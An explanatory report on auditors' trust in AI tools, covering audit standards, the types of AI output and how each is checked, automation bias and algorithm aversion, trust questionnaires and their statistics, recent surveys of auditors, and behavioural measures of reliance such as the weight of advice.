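# Auditors' trust in AI outputs: how it is measured, when it becomes over-reliance, and how it differs between countries

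## What auditors use AI for, and what trust and over-reliance mean

An external audit is an independent examination of an organisation's financial statements, which report what it owns, owes, earns and spends. Management prepares the statements, and an outside accountant, the auditor, gives an opinion on them so that investors, lenders and other readers can use them with more confidence. Auditors have long used software, and the large audit firms now also give them artificial intelligence (AI) tools that pick out odd transactions, estimate figures, summarise documents and draft text for the audit file. The auditor has to decide how far to rely on what these tools produce. An auditor can end up approving false financial statements by accepting a wrong output, or by ignoring a correct one that identified a problem the auditor had missed.

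### What an external audit does

Auditors in many countries follow the International Standards on Auditing. *International Standard on Auditing 200*, published by the International Federation of Accountants, requires the auditor to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from fraud or error. A misstatement is a difference between what the accounts show and what the accounting rules require. It is material if one could reasonably expect it, alone or with others, to change the decisions of people who use the accounts. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. The auditor gathers evidence until audit risk, the risk of giving the wrong opinion on materially misstated accounts, is acceptably low.

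Audit risk depends partly on how prone an item is to error and how well the client's own controls catch mistakes. The rest is detection risk, the chance that the auditor's procedures miss a misstatement. AI tools most directly affect detection risk. They can lower it by checking more items than a person could, but they can also raise it if the auditor stops looking wherever the tool found nothing.

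Auditors judge evidence by its quantity and quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. Most of it is, in the standard's words, "persuasive rather than conclusive". For example, an invoice makes a purchase likely but doesn't prove that the goods arrived. Auditors must therefore exercise professional scepticism, which means keeping a questioning mind and assessing evidence critically. Under *AS 1000* (2024), the corresponding American standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a sceptical auditor assumes neither that management is honest nor that it is dishonest, and considers their own possible bias as well as management's.

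Auditors bring in specialists for figures outside their own expertise, such as a valuer for a mine or an actuary for future pension costs. They then have to judge the work of someone who knows more about the subject than they do. Auditors are in much the same position when they judge an AI estimate.

When a client's figure looks wrong, the auditor proposes an adjustment. If a manufacturer values its stock at £10 million and the auditor concludes that the evidence supports only £9.2 million, the proposed adjustment is £0.8 million. Management can accept or dispute it, but if management refuses to correct a material amount, the auditor can qualify the opinion. Researchers often use the size of the adjustment to measure reliance, because it depends on which evidence the auditor believes.

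### How far AI had entered audits by 2026

The largest firms have moved from AI that answers questions to AI agents, systems that carry out several steps towards a goal without an instruction at each one. Alkan (2026), writing in the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA, reports that EY processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of journal entries (the basic records in a company's books) a year. EY handed part of that work to agents in April 2026, through a platform its staff use on about 160,000 audits a year. The agents help to assign tasks, raise review notes and send requests to clients. Agents for gathering evidence and preparing working papers were due later in the year. PwC promised to integrate AI into its 2026 audits from start to finish, and Deloitte added a network of agents to its Omnia audit platform in June, according to Umesh (2026), in *Deloitte adds unified agentic AI layer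 to Omnia audit platform*.

KPMG went further in a pilot where dozens of AI agents checked the accounts of a mid-sized listed British company while KPMG's staff carried out the normal audit (Ingham, *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans in FTSE 250*, 2026). The firm's UK head of audit, Cath Burnet, said that the agents' results agreed with the normal audit "in most cases", and that the project had reinforced her belief in human judgement. *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that KPMG also said the agents asked better questions than its accountants about some parts of the client's finances. These are KPMG's own claims about one unnamed client, and they don't include a count of the disagreements. Because the pilot compared the agents' results only with the human audit, agreement between the two doesn't show that either was right.

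Official bodies are readier to confirm that auditors' use of AI is growing than that the tools work well. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2026), which writes the international standards, described the use of AI in audits as expanding rapidly. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR, 2026) cautioned that its report on audit technology was not a comprehensive assessment of the tools or of how well they work across firms and countries.

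### Four kinds of output and how to check them

The *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) from the UK regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), lists five ways in which a large language model's text can go wrong: hallucination (invented information), omission, distortion of meaning or emphasis, faulty reasoning, and inconsistency. How much each matters and how easily an auditor can catch it depend on what the tool produces.

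An anomaly flag marks a transaction, balance or contract as unusual. The tool may flag an innocent item, which the auditor can easily discover by checking the invoice. It may also miss a bad one, which the auditor is unlikely to notice because the tool is meant to save anyone from reading the unflagged items. IAASB's *Technology Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) gives the example of a large garden centre whose auditor has a tool with 50 standard tests for journal entries. One test picks out entries made at weekends, which are normal for a shop that opens at weekends. But the centre closes in December and January, so revenue booked in those months would be suspicious, and the auditor has to write a new test to catch it.

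More elaborate flagging tools can go wrong in more places. The FRC describes a hypothetical tool in which a language model searches sales contracts for signs of risk, such as refunds, bonuses and contingent payments, and judges subtler matters, such as whether control of the goods passes over time. A separate component turns the results into a score, and contracts above a threshold go to the auditor for testing. The model can miss or misjudge a clause, and the designers can weight the results poorly or set the threshold too high. Nobody reviews the sorting contract by contract, so the firm depends on its earlier tests of the tool and on auditors noticing problems while they examine the selected contracts.

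For an independent estimate, the tool computes a figure, such as a provision for unpaid debts, that the auditor compares with the client's own. The estimate can be wrong because the data are bad or because the past is a poor guide to this client's present. It is probably the hardest of the four outputs to check against the facts, since these often emerge later. For example, whether customers will pay may become clear only after the auditor has signed. Auditors can test the inputs and assumptions and look at how earlier estimates turned out, but even these checks are partial if the model is a "black box", meaning that nobody can follow how it reached the figure. Tashkovski and Zdolšek (2026), in *Auditor’s Professional Judgement and the Emergence of Artificial Intelligence in External Auditing*, consider this opacity a particular problem for a profession that has to support its conclusions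 with clear evidence and defensible reasoning.

Auditors can easily check what a document summary says if the tool cites the passage behind each statement. Checking fully for omissions requires reading the original, which uses up much of the time the summary saved. In the FRC's example on board minutes, the hypothetical firm's auditors still read the minutes and use the summary only to direct their attention. The firm considered a more complex system that might have made this reading unnecessary, but doubted that current models could consistently deliver the quality needed. Even an accurate summary can mislead. For example, an auditor may ask a tool to find and summarise the leases in a set of contracts, mistake the result for a summary of the contracts as a whole, and so overlook other obligations that belong in the accounts.

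The most far-reaching use is drafting conclusions, such as a paragraph for the audit file on whether the client's controls are effective. The FRC imagines a tool that assesses each control separately and then combines the results. The overall conclusion may be too favourable if nobody has asked about weaknesses that the controls share. In agentic systems, small errors can also grow from one step to the next. An auditor can trace the facts in a drafted conclusion fairly quickly, but checking its reasoning requires an independent view of the question, which means redoing much of the work. Fluent prose discourages that effort. Niels van Nieuw Amerongen, an accounting professor interviewed for Nyenrode Business University's *AI in auditing* (2026), says people are tempted to take structured and persuasive text at face value.

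### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the willingness to depend on a tool's output when an error would have serious consequences. Trustworthiness is a property of the tool, roughly how reliable its outputs are for the task. Reliance is a behaviour, how far the output changes what the auditor decides or does. An auditor may rely on a tool they distrust because the firm's method requires it and the deadline is close, or trust a tool but still repeat its work by hand because a reviewer will ask for the evidence.

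AI tools are more reliable for some tasks than for others. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) called the performance of leading general-purpose systems "jagged" because they excelled at some difficult tasks and failed at some simpler ones. The FRC accordingly assumes that firms will test and approve a tool for a particular use. Trust is calibrated when it matches the tool's reliability for that use. An auditor can be sceptical and still have calibrated trust by treating the tool as the American standard treats management, without presuming that it is right or wrong.

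An auditor relies on AI appropriately by following its output when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. The output can be right or wrong, and the auditor can follow it or depart from it, which gives four cases.

| | Auditor follows the output | Auditor departs from the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance; algorithm aversion is one cause |
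| **Output is wrong** | Over-reliance; automation bias is one cause, through commission or omission errors | Appropriate reliance |

"Output" here includes cases where the tool flags nothing. An auditor who acts on a wrong output makes a commission error, and one who misses a problem because the tool did not flag it makes an omission error. The garden centre's auditor would make an omission error by running the 50 standard tests and never thinking about December.

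The table sorts cases by outcome, which is cruder than the definitions. Over-reliance means depending on an output more than its reliability, or the other evidence, justifies. Under-reliance means giving it less weight than its reliability justifies. By these definitions, an auditor who accepts a figure from an untested tool has over-relied even if the figure is correct, but accepting a wrong figure from a well-tested tool after sensible checks is not over-reliance. The IAASB's staff lean towards judging reliance by whether it was justified. They count it as over-reliance if an auditor does not understand a tool, or assumes without further thought that its outputs are fit for use. Experimenters tend to need to judge by outcomes, because they can observe these more easily than justifications.

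Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated outputs and to discount or stop seeking contrary information. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight-simulator study by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Although their instruments contradicted the advice, 75% of the pilots using the automated checklist followed it, while 25% of those using a traditional checklist made the same mistake. The contrary evidence is essential because a pilot who follows bad advice that nothing contradicts has made an error but has not shown automation bias.

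Jovchevski and his co-authors distinguish a weak form, in which people never check the contrary evidence available to them, from a strong form, in which they see it and follow the machine anyway. The IAASB's staff give an example that fits the strong form, though it involves a client's system, not an auditor's AI. An auditor sees that the system shows much higher lumber costs than last year and remembers that lumber prices have been falling, but accepts the costs because the system is specialised and highly automated.

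Researchers disagree about whether automation bias comes from saving effort, with people accepting the output instead of searching for themselves, or from trusting the machine too much. Jovchevski and colleagues report findings by Skitka and colleagues which suggest that both contribute. Belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted compliance when the contradicting information was easy to see, but attention and effort mattered far more when people had to search for it. Auditors usually have to search for evidence. If saving effort explains automation bias in audits, an auditor may over-rely on a tool without trusting it much, and a questionnaire about trust would be of little use in detecting the over-reliance.

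Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. Studies have found that people discount or override an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms human judgement. Under-reliance can also have other causes. An auditor may set aside a good output because the audit file needs a different kind of evidence, or because nobody has explained what the tool does.

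### Why calibrated trust is hard in auditing

Auditors often never learn whether they were right. Audit evidence is at best persuasive rather than conclusive, and whether something is a misstatement can itself be a matter of the auditor's judgement, so in real audits it may be impossible to say which row of the table a case belongs in. Arno Schalck, the technology chief of the accounting group PIA, makes this point in the interview from Nyenrode Business University. He adds that a second AI may not help, because errors can become hard to detect when one system validates another.

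Auditors get feedback late and on few cases, because regulators inspect only selected audits, after the auditor has signed. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* (2026) reports that in the regulators' 2025 survey, 35% of inspected audits had at least one finding, up from 34% a year earlier and a low of 26% in 2022. A finding concerns the auditor's work and doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong, so auditors learn little from it about whether they should have trusted a particular flag or estimate.

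Fraud makes the learning problem worse because it is rare. Suppose a client's books contain a million entries, 100 of them fraudulent, and a tool catches 90% of the frauds while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest entries. The auditor receives 90 true flags and 9,999 false ones, or about 111 false alarms for each real case. Anyone who checks those flags will come to expect each one to be false, even though the tool is finding most of the fraud. The ten frauds it missed won't affect the auditor's opinion of the tool, because nobody sees them.

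Missing an error can also cost far more than checking for one. If a £500 check would prevent a £1 million loss, it is worth doing whenever the chance that the output is wrong exceeds 0.05%, so even a tool that is right 99.9% of the time would need checking. Auditors cannot check every output this way, though, and time spent on one output is taken from other risks. Schalck argues that imperfect automated checks are still an improvement on the past, when staff never performed many of them or merely ticked them off. Similarly, the FRC allows a firm to accept more faulty outputs from a tool if audit risk is still lower than under the alternative procedure. To make that comparison, a firm needs a reasonable estimate of how often each method fails, which is hard to get with so little feedback.

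## Measuring trust by questionnaire

Auditors rarely learn when an AI tool was wrong, so they can trust it more or less than its reliability warrants. To measure this mismatch, researchers first have to measure trust, and they usually do so with questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use them.

A trust questionnaire is a list of statements, or items, about a system. Respondents rate how far they agree with each item, often from 1 to 7, and the researcher averages the ratings into a score. Several items work better than one because people can misread an item, and averaging tends to cancel out such errors.

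### The Jian scale

The trust questionnaire that AI researchers use most often predates modern AI. Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published it in 2000. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) had already described how they built it, starting from words rather than from a theory of trust. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged whether each of 138 words had to do with trust, and suggested others. Another 120 students rated the 96 words that remained, and 30 more compared the 30 strongest words in pairs. The team grouped the words that people found similar and wrote statements to match the groups. Every participant was a native English speaker at one American university.

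The resulting questionnaire has 12 items. Seven express trust, for example that the system is reliable, and five express distrust, for example that the respondent is wary of it. Some items fit audit software badly. For example, an auditor could easily take the item about whether the system "provides security" as a question about protecting client data.

The scale became popular despite little reported testing. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on people and robots, found that it met only 6 of their 13 criteria (*Trust in Automation*, 2025). The original paper doesn't define trust or report any test of reliability or validity. The students had rated single words, and the reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested the finished statements. Researchers often change the wording again to suit their own system, and Scharowski and colleagues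 note that they rarely check whether the altered version still works.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Other scales are based on a theory of why people trust. In 1995 Roger Mayer and colleagues proposed that we trust others after judging their ability, their benevolence (whether they wish us well) and their integrity (whether they keep to principles we accept). John Lee and Katrina See later adapted the idea to machines, where people judge performance (what the machine does), process (how it works) and purpose (why somebody built it).

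Software has no goodwill, so questions about benevolence have to concern the people behind it. Körber's 19-item questionnaire, reproduced in HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), has items on whether the system works reliably and interprets situations correctly, and on whether its developers are trustworthy and care about the user's well-being. The developer of an audit tool may be a software company or the auditor's own firm. Either may want to save hours as well as find misstatements, so an auditor could reasonably think the tool capable but doubt its developer's motives.

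People do seem to care about motives. In one of the experiments in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025), American volunteers read about an AI assistant that recommends phone plans. Some read that it had put sponsored plans first without saying so, and others that it had ranked plans on quality alone. Average trust on the Jian scale was 2.8 out of 7 in the first group and 5.1 in the second.

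Scales like these measure perceived trustworthiness, which is a reason to trust a tool rather than trust itself. An auditor may consider a tool capable and honestly made, and still refuse to rely on it for a large provision because a mistake would be too serious.

### Technology-acceptance models

Technology-acceptance models come from research into why people adopt software. In the original 1980s version, people intend to use a system if they find it useful and easy to use. Later versions add colleagues' expectations and the support available, and replace usefulness with "performance expectancy", the belief that the system will help one do the job better. *Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Audit Quality* (Hady and Mudhaffar, 2025) treats performance expectancy as the link between AI adoption and audit quality in accounting firms in East Java, Indonesia.

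An auditor may intend to use a tool only because the firm requires it, so a high intention to use it is not always a sign of trust, though readers often take it as one. Trust and intention are hard to separate even in studies that measure both. McGrath and colleagues could account for 70% to 88% of the variation in people's intention to follow an AI system from their trust score, their background and the version they had read about. Trust was by far the strongest predictor. But respondents answered both sets of questions in one sitting, about a system they had only read about. Agreement with the item "I can trust the system" correlated with stated intention at 0.81 to 0.92, so high that people may have been answering nearly the same question twice.

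The table below paraphrases items from the three kinds of questionnaire and shows how a researcher might reword them for auditors.

| Kind of questionnaire | General item | Possible wording for an audit tool |
|---|---|---|
| Jian scale, trust | The system is dependable | I can depend on this tool to flag the journal entries that need testing |
| Jian scale, distrust | I feel wary of the system | I am wary of the risk scores this tool gives to sales contracts |
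| Jian scale, distrust | The system will do harm | This tool's estimates could lead me to accept a misstated provision |
| Ability | The system reads situations correctly | This tool can tell a seasonal rise in sales from a suspicious one |
| Benevolence | The developers care about my interests | The people who built this tool put finding misstatements ahead of saving hours |
| Integrity | The developers are honest | The supplier tells us about the errors it knows of |
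| Acceptance, usefulness | The system would improve my work | This tool helps me test lease contracts more thoroughly |
| Acceptance, intention | I plan to use the system | I intend to use this tool on my next audit |

### How researchers score and check a scale

To get one score from the Jian scale, researchers reverse the distrust items by subtracting each answer from 8, so that a 2 for wariness becomes a 6, and then average all 12 answers. Before relying on the score, they should check its reliability, meaning its freedom from random error. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which reflects how far people who score high on one item also score high on the others:

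α = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total scores)

Here k is the number of items, and variance measures how widely the answers spread. Suppose four auditors rate a tool on three items.

| | Confident in it | It is reliable | Can trust it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor A | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Auditor B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Auditor C | 4 | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| Auditor D | 6 | 5 | 6 | 17 |

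The item variances are 2, 1 and 2.5, which add up to 5.5, and the variance of the totals is 14.5. Alpha is therefore 3/2 × (1 − 5.5/14.5), or about 0.93. Researchers commonly want at least 0.7 or 0.8. If the three answers had varied independently, the variance of the totals would also have been 5.5 and alpha would have been zero.

Alpha rises with the number of items, so a long questionnaire can have a high alpha even if its items are only weakly correlated. If items have equal variances and an average correlation of r, alpha equals kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of items. With an average correlation of 0.3, three items give an alpha of 0.56 and 12 items give 0.84. A high alpha also doesn't mean that the items measure one thing. McGrath and colleagues obtained an alpha of 0.94 for the whole Jian scale but found that its items fell into two groups. They also found that the item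 on familiarity with the system correlated only weakly with the rest; an auditor can distrust a tool because they know it well.

Validity, whether the scale measures what the researcher thinks it measures, is harder to establish. One test is whether scores change when the system does. Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 American residents two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. The AI performed well in one video and failed in the other. The failing chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. Average trust was 4.6 for the good chatbot and 2.0 for the bad one, with a similar gap for the cars. So scores on the Jian scale differ between a good system and a terrible one. Auditors face a finer distinction, perhaps between a tool that is right 97% of the time and one that is right 92% of the time, which these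 experiments did not test.

Another test is whether the items measure the same thing. Scharowski's team found that a single score fitted the answers poorly and that separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better, though still not well on every measure of fit. The two scores correlated at −0.70. Jian's team had reported about −0.95 and concluded that trust and distrust were opposites, but their figure compared average ratings of words, not people's feelings about a particular system. Scharowski's team acknowledges a weakness in the newer result. All the distrust items are negative statements, which people sometimes misread or skip over, and this can make one attitude look like two.

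An auditor might well trust a tool to extract figures but distrust its conclusions, and a single score hides this. Someone who answers 6 to all 12 Jian items, expressing both strong trust and strong distrust, averages 4.3 after the distrust items are reversed. Someone who answers 2 to every item, perhaps because they hardly know the tool and have no firm views of it, averages a similar 3.7.

The scores also reflect the person answering and the questionnaire itself. In McGrath's experiments, people who tend to trust machines gave higher scores to the well-behaved systems. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found evidence that the original Jian scale skews answers towards the positive. A score of 5 is therefore hard to interpret alone, and scores are more useful for comparing two tools or two groups of auditors. Comparisons between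 countries also need measurement invariance, meaning that the questionnaire works the same way in each.

### What survey models can show about causes

Researchers often analyse answers like these with a structural equation model. They treat trust, perceived usefulness and so on as hidden quantities, each measured imperfectly by several items. They then specify which quantities they assume affect which others, and estimate the strength of each effect from the correlations. The method allows for some of the error in individual items and can show when a theory fits the data badly, but it normally cannot establish the direction of cause and effect from a single survey.

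A causal model can fit questionnaire data well even if it has the causes in the wrong order. Suppose auditors' opinion of a tool's ability correlates at 0.6 with their trust in it, and their trust correlates at 0.5 with their intention to use it. If their opinion of its ability affects their intention only through trust, the two should correlate at 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. But the correlation would also be 0.3 if auditors who had already decided to use the tool came to trust it, and then persuaded themselves of its ability. The two models fit equally well, so the fit is no reason to prefer either. A general enthusiasm for technology could also raise all three answers.

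The causal language of such studies can obscure the fact that they show only correlations. *Human-AI collaboration in internal auditing* (2026) describes how AI capabilities "influence" the quality of internal audits, based on one survey of 150 accounting and audit staff at listed Jordanian companies. A correlation in that survey could equally arise because companies with good internal audit departments are more willing to buy AI.

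Random assignment avoids this problem. Scharowski's and McGrath's teams randomly assigned people to different versions of a system, so the system's behaviour must have caused the large differences in trust. But neither team randomly assigned trust itself, so the link between trust and intention remains a correlation.

### Recent surveys of auditors

The most specific of three recent surveys comes from the University of Hamburg. In *Auditing Corporate Disclosures with the Assistance of Task-Specific Artificial Intelligence*, Fabian and Ratzinger-Sakel (2026) surveyed staff at the German arm of one of the Big Four audit firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) about a single tool. It helps to audit the management report, where a company's managers discuss its business and prospects, by finding passages and matching them to the disclosures the law requires.

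Respondents thought that the tool made their work more effective and efficient, but less so for complex qualitative matters, such as linguistic nuance and statements about strategy, according to the University of Hamburg. Trust in the outputs varied with people's role, expertise and involvement in the firm's digital projects, and some respondents worried about over-reliance and loss of skill. Because everyone had the same tool in mind, the answers are easier to interpret than opinions about AI in general. But they are still perceptions, and an auditor who believes that the tool helps to find misstatements may be wrong. They also come from one firm, and the researchers have not made their data available to others.

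Caseware, which sells audit software, paid the research company IDC for a much larger survey of 1,005 people in audit and accounting (Caseware, *New Research Shows Two-Thirds of Audit and Accounting Professionals Actively Embrace AI*, 2026). About 40% were in the United States and the rest were in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. All were directors, vice-presidents, executives or partners. The published method does not include how IDC recruited them. Of the respondents, 53% agreed or strongly agreed that AI tools can improve audit quality, and 64% said that auditors should always validate AI outputs that support their conclusions.

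Results from the same survey can differ widely depending on how the answers are counted. Accounting Today's *Auditors worry AI undermines professional judgment, trust* reported that 88% of auditors saw a risk to professional judgement, while Williams (2026), in *US audit firms shift focus from AI adoption to oversight*, reported 36% from the same survey. The higher figure includes everyone who agreed "to at least some degree", and the lower one probably counts only firmer agreement.

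IDC asked respondents to name the single biggest barrier to adopting AI. Only 8% chose ethical concerns or trust, while 34% chose cost. Caseware's *Audit and accounting professionals embrace AI with a focus on human judgment* concludes from the 8% that doubt about the technology is not what holds firms back. But that figure excludes anyone who worried about trust but worried more about cost.

DataSnipper, another seller of audit software, claims that auditors' trust in AI fell as their use of it rose. In its *AI Report for Audit and Finance* (2026), the share of professionals who trust AI "to deliver quality and scale" rises from 74% in 2023 to 77%, then 78%, before dropping to 55% in 2026. The company describes the 2026 sample as "200+" responses from accounting, financial services and other industries, so not all of them came from auditors. It has not published its sampling method or the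 full questionnaire. *Help Shape the 2026 AI Report for Audit and Finance* was an open invitation on the company's blog, which suggests that at least some respondents selected themselves. By contrast, Ipsos' *AI and the Future of the Global Chartered Accountancy Profession* (2025) gives its fieldwork dates and explains that the participating accountancy institutes surveyed their own members.

Chance would rarely shift the difference between two random samples of 200 by more than about nine points, so it can't explain a fall of 23. But the samples were probably not random, and different kinds of people may have answered each year. In 2026, 79% of partners and other leaders trusted AI, against 50% of staff without managerial duties, so a change in the mix of respondents could move the total a long way without anybody changing their mind. The wording of the question may have changed too. DataSnipper's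 *83% of Auditors Are Inclined to Stay at Firm with AI Initiatives* (2023) referred to trust in AI to deliver "quality and scale", but the following year the company wrote "quality and efficiency".

The evidence that use caused the fall is weaker still. DataSnipper's chief executive, Vidya Peters, writes in *Trust in AI Fell* that trust "fell hardest among the people using AI the most". But in the company's own figures for 2026, trust was 70% among people with AI fully embedded in their work, 48% among those who used it only for specific tasks, and 20% among those who didn't use it. Peters cites the gap between partners and junior staff as evidence, yet according to the report, partners use AI as much as anyone. DataSnipper gives these breakdowns only for 2026, so they cannot show which group's trust fell most.

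If heavier users trust AI more, a rise in use should by itself have raised average trust. It also isn't clear how much use rose, because the two reports measured it differently. DataSnipper's *AI Report 2025* (2025) gives the share of respondents who used AI in their day-to-day work (66%), while the 2026 report gives the shares who had used it in some form (95%) and who had fully embedded it (10%). Trust may really have fallen as people met more of AI's mistakes, but the survey is weak evidence of this. DataSnipper also stands to gain from the finding, since its report recommends the kind of product the company sells, tools made for auditors that link each result to its source.

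### Why stated trust may not predict behaviour

Auditors have professional reasons to give the expected answer. Standards require them to be sceptical, and many firms want them to be enthusiastic about AI, so their answers can understate or overstate their trust. Answers to Caseware's question on validation are especially likely to be distorted, because few partners would tell a surveyor that auditors may skip the checks, even if their own teams sometimes do. The 64% who said "always" were endorsing a rule, and IDC did not observe whether they follow it.

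Respondents who overstate their trust in a survey also face no consequences, such as having to defend a wrong figure to an inspector. Most respondents also interpret "AI" differently. One auditor may think of a general chatbot, and another of a tool that the firm has tested on thousands of ledgers. The products changed greatly between 2023 and 2026, so even an unchanged question about "AI" would have been about different software by the end of that period.

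A general question about trust also covers tasks that auditors regard very differently. In DataSnipper's 2026 survey, 80% of respondents were comfortable with AI extracting data on its own, 69% with it identifying risks and 38% with it giving the final sign-off on an audit. Someone who would let AI extract data but not sign off an audit has no obvious answer to a general question, and their answer won't show what they would do with an AI estimate of unpaid debts.

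People's stated trust in a tool can differ from how much they rely on it, even when they have just used it. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, Solans, Beretta and colleagues (2022) had more than 400 online volunteers play an oil-drilling game, most of them with an AI suggesting where to drill. The researchers varied the AI's accuracy without telling the players, and measured reliance by how close each player drilled to the suggested spot. Players relied more on the more accurate versions, but their answers to eight questions afterwards about their confidence and trust in the AI depended less on its accuracy than their drilling had. They had adjusted to the AI's accuracy without being fully aware of it, so a questionnaire alone would have understated how well they told good advice from bad. Auditors may differ from these players, because the game had low stakes and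 needed no expertise.

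## Measuring reliance by what auditors do

Recording what people do with a tool's output avoids some of the problems with questionnaires. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed its recommendations, so stated reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. But behaviour is hard to interpret too, because an auditor's decision also depends on the client, the deadline and the firm's rules.

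### The size of the proposed adjustment

Suppose a client has set aside $3 million for unpaid debts, and an AI tool estimates that it needs $10 million. An auditor who fully accepts the tool's estimate proposes an adjustment of $7 million, and one who accepts the client's figure proposes none. A researcher can treat any adjustment between the two as partial reliance.

This measure suits experiments on auditors because proposing adjustments is part of their normal work and the amounts directly affect the accounts. It also makes groups easy to compare. For example, researchers could randomly assign auditors to receive the same estimate of a bank's loan losses from either an AI system or a human specialist, then compare the adjustments they propose. A difference too large to be chance must come from the source of the estimate, but it doesn't show which group was right. If auditors propose $5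 million on average after hearing from a person and $4 million after hearing from an AI, they may be trusting people too much or the AI too little.

The size of the adjustment also depends on things other than reliance. Auditors may propose less than they believe necessary because they expect the client to resist, or more because they expect to bargain. They may accept the tool's figure but propose no adjustment because the difference is immaterial. Some would have proposed the same adjustment without the tool.

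### Weight of advice

Psychologists who study advice separate its influence from what people already thought by asking for a judgement before the advice and another after it. They then calculate the weight of advice, the share of the distance between the first judgement and the advice that the final judgement covers:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

If an auditor first judges that the client needs $4 million, sees the tool's estimate of $10 million and settles on $7 million, the weight of advice is (7 − 4) ÷ (10 − 4), or 0.5. Ignoring the tool gives 0 and adopting its figure gives 1. The client has recorded $3 million, so this auditor proposes an adjustment of $4 million. A colleague who started at $7 million and ignored the tool would propose the same adjustment, but with a weight of advice of 0.

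Most people give advice less weight than their own opinion, whoever gives it. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 37% of the way towards advice when they had no reason to think it good or bad, and 48% of the way when the adviser's description suggested it was good. An auditor who moves 40% of the way towards an AI estimate, a weight of 0.4, is therefore not necessarily showing algorithm aversion. To detect aversion, a researcher needs a second group that receives the same estimate from a person.

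Averages can also mislead. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) points out that an average weight of 0.3 could come from someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely the other 30%. Earlier studies had found that weights cluster around 0, 0.5 and 1. Researchers should publish the whole distribution, because an auditor who accepts three estimates in ten outright poses a different risk from one who moves slightly towards all ten. In the paper's experiment, 89 people estimated the proportions of two colours on a screen with a machine's help, and most averaged its answer with their own. However, they saw the correct answer after each attempt, which auditors seldom do.

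The formula can't be used when the tool agrees with the auditor's first judgement, because the denominator is zero. Researchers have to drop these cases, although agreement may persuade an auditor to stop looking for evidence. When the two figures are close, a small adjustment can also produce an extreme weight. An auditor who starts at $9.9 million, sees the tool's figure of $10 million and ends at $10.2 million has a weight of 3. Schultze and Chen (2025) note in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* that researchers commonly raise weights below 0 to 0 and cut those above 1 to 1. This keeps a few extreme weights from distorting the average, but it gives an auditor who moved away from the tool's figure the same weight of 0 as one who ignored it.

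The best weight to give a tool's advice depends on how much information the auditor and the tool each have. Schultze and Chen asked 83 German students to estimate the rainfall in 72 Asian cities from imperfect measurements. A simulated colleague offered an estimate based on other, equally precise measurements. The best weight here is the colleague's share of all the measurements, so a student with one measurement should give a weight of 0.75 to a colleague with three. Over the whole experiment the two had equal information, so the best average weight was 0.5. The students' average was 0.45, a slight under-reliance.

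No one can count measurements like this in an audit. The auditor and the tool also tend to work from the same ledger, so if the client has falsified it, both may be wrong in the same direction, and averaging their figures won't cancel the errors. Weight of advice measures how far the auditor moved toward the tool's figure, but researchers need other information to decide whether that was too far.

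### Switching to the tool's answer

Many audit questions have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a contract needs further testing. The simplest measure for these is the agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the AI tool's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) pairs it with the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the tool's answer. Neither measure accounts for whether the tool was right.

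Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that do:

relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept their right answer ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

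Suppose an auditor classifies 100 contracts as risky or safe, sees the tool's classification of each, and answers again.

| Auditor's first answer | Tool's answer | Contracts | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 58 | 58 |
| Wrong | Right | 22 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 78 |

The auditor's relative AI reliance is 11 ÷ 22, or 0.5, and their relative self-reliance is 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75. They switched in 14 of the 34 disagreements, a switch fraction of 41%. The agreement fraction is 80%, but 66 of the 80 agreements existed before the auditor saw the tool's answer.

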